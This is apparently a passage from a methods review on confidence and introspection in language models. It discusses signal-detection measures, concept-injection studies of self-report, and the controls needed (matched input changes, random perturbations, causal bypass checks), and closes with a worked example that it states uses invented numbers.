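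The researchers also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. This shifted the choice criterion away from the risky answer in most cases. GPT-5's criterion c was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. Sensitivity (d') changed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons, though the change reached 41% in one of them. Instructions can therefore move a language model's choice criterion, often with little change in sensitivity. The models did not rate their confidence, so the experiment does not show that confidence and accuracy dissociate.

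Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves. They also warn that the results may change with the prompt, the rating scale or the amount of reasoning, and that their measures assume equal variance.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested that assumption in four small open models, using 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness. Confidence was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The questions were open-ended rather than a choice between two answers, so there was no proper d' to compare with meta-d'. Cacioli calculated the ratio of meta-d' to d' in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it because the method forced the ratio close to 1.

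Cacioli instead measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removed. On one set of questions, this share ranged from 15% to 30% across models. More randomness lowered accuracy in all four models but barely changed the share in three of them. Accuracy can therefore fall while confidence stays about as informative, but these results don't show whether average confidence stayed the same.

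An earlier version had also reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That result came largely from a faulty automatic scorer, which had missed 53% of one model's correct answers because they were inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, the relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. In a later check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer rejected were right. Such errors could also make two conditions look matched in accuracy when they are not.

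The finding of unequal variance held after the correction. Cacioli converted two shares with z, the share of correct answers above each confidence threshold and the share of wrong answers above it, and plotted the first against the second. If confidence follows a bell curve for both correct and wrong answers, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by that for correct ones, so equal variance gives a slope of 1.

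| Model | Slope, first question set | Slope, second question set |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.18 | 1.30 |

Cacioli's slopes compare confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, whereas variance neglect and Miyoshi and Lau's account concern the evidence that different conditions or stimuli produce. Confidence in right and wrong answers can differ in spread even when the underlying noise is equal. In the bell-curve example, the distance from the criterion gives a slope of about 0.9 at a d' of 1 and about 0.8 at a d' of 2. A single signal with equal variance could therefore produce slopes below 1, like those of Mistral and Llama-3-Instruct, but slopes above 1, like those of Llama-3-Base, need another explanation.

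## Choosing a design for a neural network and the controls it needs

A researcher can read a network's internal evidence and change it directly, which solves the main problem of the human experiments. But most image classifiers and language models have no internal noise, so to test claim 1 she has to keep the input fixed and change something inside the network. Sampling a language model's words at random doesn't help much, because this randomness enters after the model has computed its probabilities.

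The table lists the human designs with their closest counterparts in neural networks. The margin is the evidence for the network's answer minus the evidence for the runner-up, for example the difference between their logits.

| Human design | Network counterpart | What carries over | What breaks | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy | Adjusting images or questions until accuracy is equal | Many trials allow a precise match | Equal accuracy can hide different margins | Match the margin too |
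| Raising the evidence for both answers | Raising contrast and noise together, or strengthening both options | Nearly the whole procedure | Many explanations predict the same result | Match the margin; vary the training images |
| Shifting attention | Nothing clearly equivalent; a cue in the prompt comes closest | The cue can come before or after the image | Attention weights are not human selective attention | Check that the cue helps one place and harms another |
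| Stimulating the brain | Noise or steering at a chosen layer | Same input, different internal state | The change can affect the report directly | Matched input change; random perturbations |
| Blindsight | Damage that spares choices | The same network before and after | The confidence output has had no time to adapt | Retrain the confidence output |
| Rating confidence before or after choosing | Hiding or showing the earlier answer | The researcher can delete the answer | Deleting it also deletes the activity stored there | Give the same text to an undisturbed copy |

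### What carries over from each design

Changes in overall strength are the easiest to copy, because a program can generate thousands of images and adjust their contrast and noise until accuracy is equal. But the result reveals little about where confidence comes from, since variance neglect, partial underweighting of the rejected answer and a large number of possible answers all predict higher confidence for strong images. In Webb's image classifiers, the choice of training images could enlarge, remove or reverse this difference in confidence. Strengthening only the weaker of two stimuli, as in Rahnev's simulation with dots, distinguishes better between explanations. Average confidence then falls under the balance-of-evidence rule but rises under the positive-evidence rule. It rises because the network chooses whichever stimulus gives more evidence on that trial, and the larger of the two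 values is now higher on average.

Attention has no clear counterpart, although transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain components called attention heads. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, give the standard formula for the weight that a head puts on an earlier token s:

weight on s = exp(q·kₛ / √d) / [sum of exp(q·k / √d) over all tokens the head can read]

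Here q and k are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the current token and the token it reads, respectively. The head copies more information from tokens with larger weights. Since the weights add up to 1, a head that puts more weight on one token puts less on the others. But Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which can favour different tokens, so putting more weight on the left grating in some heads doesn't necessarily make the network worse at judging the right one. People who attend to one side, by contrast, usually see the other side less well.

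A cue in the prompt, such as a sentence saying that the left grating will probably matter, comes closer. The researcher should first check that it raises d' for the left grating and lowers it for the right one. In most language models, a cue can change the activity at the image's tokens only if it comes before the image. The same cue placed after the image gives the same information, so if only the early cue raises confidence, the information alone can't be the reason. Human cueing experiments have trouble separating the effect of a cue's information from its effect on how the image is processed.

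Adding noise to a chosen layer, or steering it, imitates TMS without the clicking sound or muscle twitches, and the researcher can repeat the intervention at the same strength in exactly the same place. However, the intervention may affect the confidence report directly instead of through the evidence.

To imitate blindsight in a neural network, a researcher can damage an early layer while keeping the network's choices accurate. In Webb's networks, such damage made confidence low and uninformative. But the confidence output had been trained on undamaged signals, so it may have failed only because the damaged signals were unfamiliar. The researcher can test this by freezing the rest of the network and retraining the confidence output on the damaged network's right and wrong answers. She should also retrain an undamaged copy for equally long and test both on new images.

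If confidence becomes informative again with the newly trained output, the information survived the damage but the old output couldn't use it. If it doesn't, the researcher should try a deeper confidence output before concluding that the information is gone, because a single layer may be too simple to extract it. Recovery would not show that the network can detect its own damage, since the training labels showed it which answers were wrong.

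### Reports of injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report changes to their own activity. Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activity after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. The reports are about an internal change rather than confidence in an answer, but confidence experiments that use stimulation need the same controls.

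At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The injections also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

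Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, not rely on the model's earlier output, and come from an internal representation of that state. The last condition is close to claim 3, and he accepts that he did not demonstrate it directly.

The 20% may reflect a strict criterion as much as poor sensitivity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction linked to refusing requests from the activity of Gemma 3 27B. Correct reports that something had been injected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false ones from 0% to 7.3%. If the original rate of false reports was really 0.1% rather than zero, sensitivity (d') barely changed, from 1.85 to 1.81, and a looser criterion could explain the whole rise.

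Noticing an injection and naming it also seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it. Macar and colleagues traced the two abilities to largely different mechanisms in Gemma. Naming is weaker evidence of monitoring than noticing is, because adding a pattern for "bread" can by itself make a model more likely to produce the word "bread".

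### Correct reports that bypass the state

An intervention can produce a correct report that doesn't depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose a researcher adds a pattern that makes a language model's evidence worse and, separately, makes the phrase "not sure" more likely. Accuracy and confidence fall together, as if the model had detected the poor evidence, but confidence would have fallen even with the evidence intact.

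Morris and Plunkett first thought that Lindsey's yes-or-no question avoided this problem, because a pattern for "bread" is unrelated to being injected. A reader replied that the pattern might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that answering "yes" gives it a chance to do so. Morris and Plunkett then added a note accepting that the problem might remain. In a further test, Lindsey asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that answering "no" gave it the same chance. Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials, which is fairly good evidence against this particular bypass.

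Training can also produce reports that don't depend on the state they are supposed to describe. Tang and colleagues trained hundreds of models to report internal signals, such as the activity of a single unit. After ordinary training, the reports closely followed the unit's natural activity. But when the researchers replaced that activity with a different value, the reports often failed to follow, especially for units in late layers. The models had learned to predict the activity from other signals that usually accompany it. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed this.

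A confidence output could have the same fault if it learns which images are usually hard instead of using the evidence behind the choice. Testing it only on ordinary images would not reveal this, so the researcher also needs to change the evidence and check that confidence changes with it. An output that responds only to artificial changes may be detecting anomalies rather than using the evidence in ordinary trials.

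Replacing activity can also test whether stimulation affects confidence other than through the evidence. The researcher restores the evidence to its original values but leaves the rest of the disturbance in place. If confidence still changes, at least part of the effect bypassed the evidence.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used replacements of this kind to trace how models report an injection. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked the model for the position. Three models chose the correct position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, against a chance level of 10%, although the researchers had first kept only the concepts that worked best. Restoring 32 attention heads, about 3 to 4% of the total, to their values from a run without injection made the models answer "none" more often.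 One or two later heads helped select the position the models named. A model that answers "none" may therefore still contain information about the injection.

### An input change with the same effect

A model might report an injection in response to anything unusual, not just a change to its internal state. To test this, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection, but with text telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of these trials and on only 10.9% of trials with a real one. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one version of the prompt with three options.

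| What the researchers did | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Nothing | 12% | 22% | 66% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably distinguish an internal intervention from a change to the input. Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for manipulated prompts, but this may only mean that the injections affected it more. The researchers used the same concepts in both conditions but didn't match the size of the effect, and Llama answered "nothing" on 55% of manipulated prompts even though the text was visible.

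Vision-language models can also confuse the two sources. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B while it viewed an image, and asked it separately what it saw and whether it detected a thought. The model named the injected concept as a thought, and not as something visible, on 35% of trials with a blank grey image, but on only 3% when the image contained an unrelated object. It reported seeing the concept more often when the injection was stronger, from 0% of trials at the weakest strength to 51% at four times that strength. Two conditions with different images could therefore produce different reports even if the internal change were identical.

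In a confidence experiment, the researcher would look for a change to the image, such as added speckle, that lowers accuracy and shifts the margins as much as the internal noise does. If confidence changes equally in both conditions, it responds to poor evidence regardless of where the problem arose. This result is compatible with claim 1, but it gives no sign of a process that distinguishes a poor image from disturbed processing. If confidence changes differently, the reason may still be that the speckle is visible in only one condition.

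Even a network that passed this test might not satisfy claim 3. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a threshold. To check for such a rule, a researcher can test the network with unusually strong activity but no intervention, and then with an intervention that doesn't make activity unusually strong.

### Random perturbations of equal size and equal effect

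Any large disturbance might change a report, so researchers also inject random directions. In Lindsey's experiment, random directions had to be about four times as strong as a typical concept injection to have any effect, and at that strength Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100 injections. In Zou's position task, accuracy was below chance with random directions of the same size as the concept directions.

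*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that a random perturbation is a weak control if it matches the steering perturbation only in size. If a network's activity at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%. When a researcher steers along the evidence for one answer, a random perturbation of equal size will therefore hardly change that evidence, so a small effect on confidence would be unsurprising.

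A better control adjusts the random perturbation until its downstream effect matches that of the main intervention. Ferrara did this by measuring how much each perturbation changed next-token probabilities. The effects matched within about 1% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the random perturbation's effect was about 40% too large in Mistral 7B, and the other six models had only the weaker control. In a confidence experiment, the researcher would match the effects on accuracy and margins. Measuring the main intervention's effect also matters because other parts of a network can compensate for local damage.

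Ferrara scaled, zeroed or replaced activity instead of injecting concepts. None of the eight models' yes-or-no reports usefully distinguished these interventions from sham runs, in which he changed nothing. In the two models he examined further, a simple classifier detected the interventions from the same activity with 96% and 75% accuracy, so the activity contained information that the untrained models' reports didn't reflect. A copy of Qwen trained to report interventions identified all 100 new interventions, with no false alarms in 100 sham runs.

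On every trial that Ferrara could score, Qwen answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 86% in sham runs and 62% after an intervention. A confidence rating can therefore contain information that a yes-or-no answer does not. Sham runs were the only control in this comparison, so a general disturbance could also have lowered confidence. Qwen also had the strongest result of the eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it.

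### Hiding the earlier answer

A language model that rates its confidence after answering can base the rating on the text of its answer or on the label that marks the answer as its own. Seeing its first answer made Gemma 3 12B more confident in it. Hiding the answer removes this influence but can also remove the confidence signal under study, because Gemma 3 27B stores information about its confidence at the token right after the answer.

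The researcher can instead leave the text in place and give it to an undisturbed copy of the model. If the copy's ratings separate right from wrong answers equally well, the original ratings need not depend on anything private to the original run. Ferrara uses such a copy as a control for reports of interventions.

The timing of the intervention also matters, because steering that is still active while the model reads the question may change how it processes the question. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by injecting a concept during an earlier part of the conversation, keeping the visible text fixed, and removing the injection before asking about it. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could still access activity stored from the earlier part. When the prompt included a document explaining how introspection might work, the injection raised the probability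 of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Random noise of equal size had almost no effect. But concept injections also raised the probability of a wrong "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Control questions therefore need to include some that the model finds hard, because questions with obvious answers could miss a shift towards "yes" that appears only when the model is uncertain.

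### A worked test with invented numbers

Suppose a network judges the tilt of 1,000 gratings in each of two conditions. The researcher adds noise to the image in condition A and to an early layer in condition B, adjusting the noise until accuracy is 75% in both. Mean confidence is 70% in A and 78% in B, so this is a confidence-accuracy dissociation.

She then sorts the trials by margin. All the numbers in the table are invented. In this first version, confidence at each margin is the same in both conditions.

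| Margin | Share of trials, A | Share of trials, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Confidence, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 30% | 61% | 55% | 56% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 85% | 75% | 76% |
| Large | 20% | 40% | 95% | 90% | 96% |

To hold the margin equal, she gives B the same mix of margins as A:

0.5 × 56 + 0.3 × 76 + 0.2 × 96 = 70

The 8-point gap vanishes. B had higher confidence only because it had more large margins, so one rule that turns margins into confidence is enough to explain the dissociation. This is variance neglect, since a margin of a given size is less reliable in B but produces the same confidence. This result does not support claims 2 or 3. It can still support claim 1 if she shows the same image repeatedly in B and confidence follows the changes in margin caused by internal noise.

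She also needs to estimate how large a gap she could miss. If ratings at a given margin have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around a measured gap of zero is about ±1.4 points with this many trials, so she can rule out a gap close to 8 points.

Now suppose that both conditions had A's mix of margins, with mean confidence still at 70% and 78%. Confidence at small, medium and large margins might be 60%, 76% and 86% in A, and 68%, 84% and 94% in B. The gap stays at 8 points, so something other than the margin affects confidence. There are several candidates:

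- The visible noise in A may lower confidence because the network has learned that noisy images are hard. She can test this by adding visible noise to B in a part of the image that doesn't affect accuracy or the margins.
- The internal noise may reach the confidence output without going through the evidence. Restoring the evidence while leaving the rest of the disturbance in place would test this.
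- Confidence may depend on total evidence as well as the margin. If the gap disappears when she also matches the total, that supports claim 2.

She should also measure the margin at the layer that feeds the confidence output. If she measures it at another layer, a gap could remain even though choice and confidence use the same evidence.

A remaining gap of this kind would not support claim 3, because the network is more confident in B without being more accurate. For the trials in the table, a process that accurately estimated reliability would give lower confidence in B than in A at every margin (55%, 75% and 90%, compared with 61%, 85% and 95%). If the network did this for internal noise that was absent from its training, and the other controls ruled out simpler cues, that would be good evidence for claim 3. Mean confidence would then be 75% in both conditions, so a researcher who compared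 only mean confidence would miss the effect.
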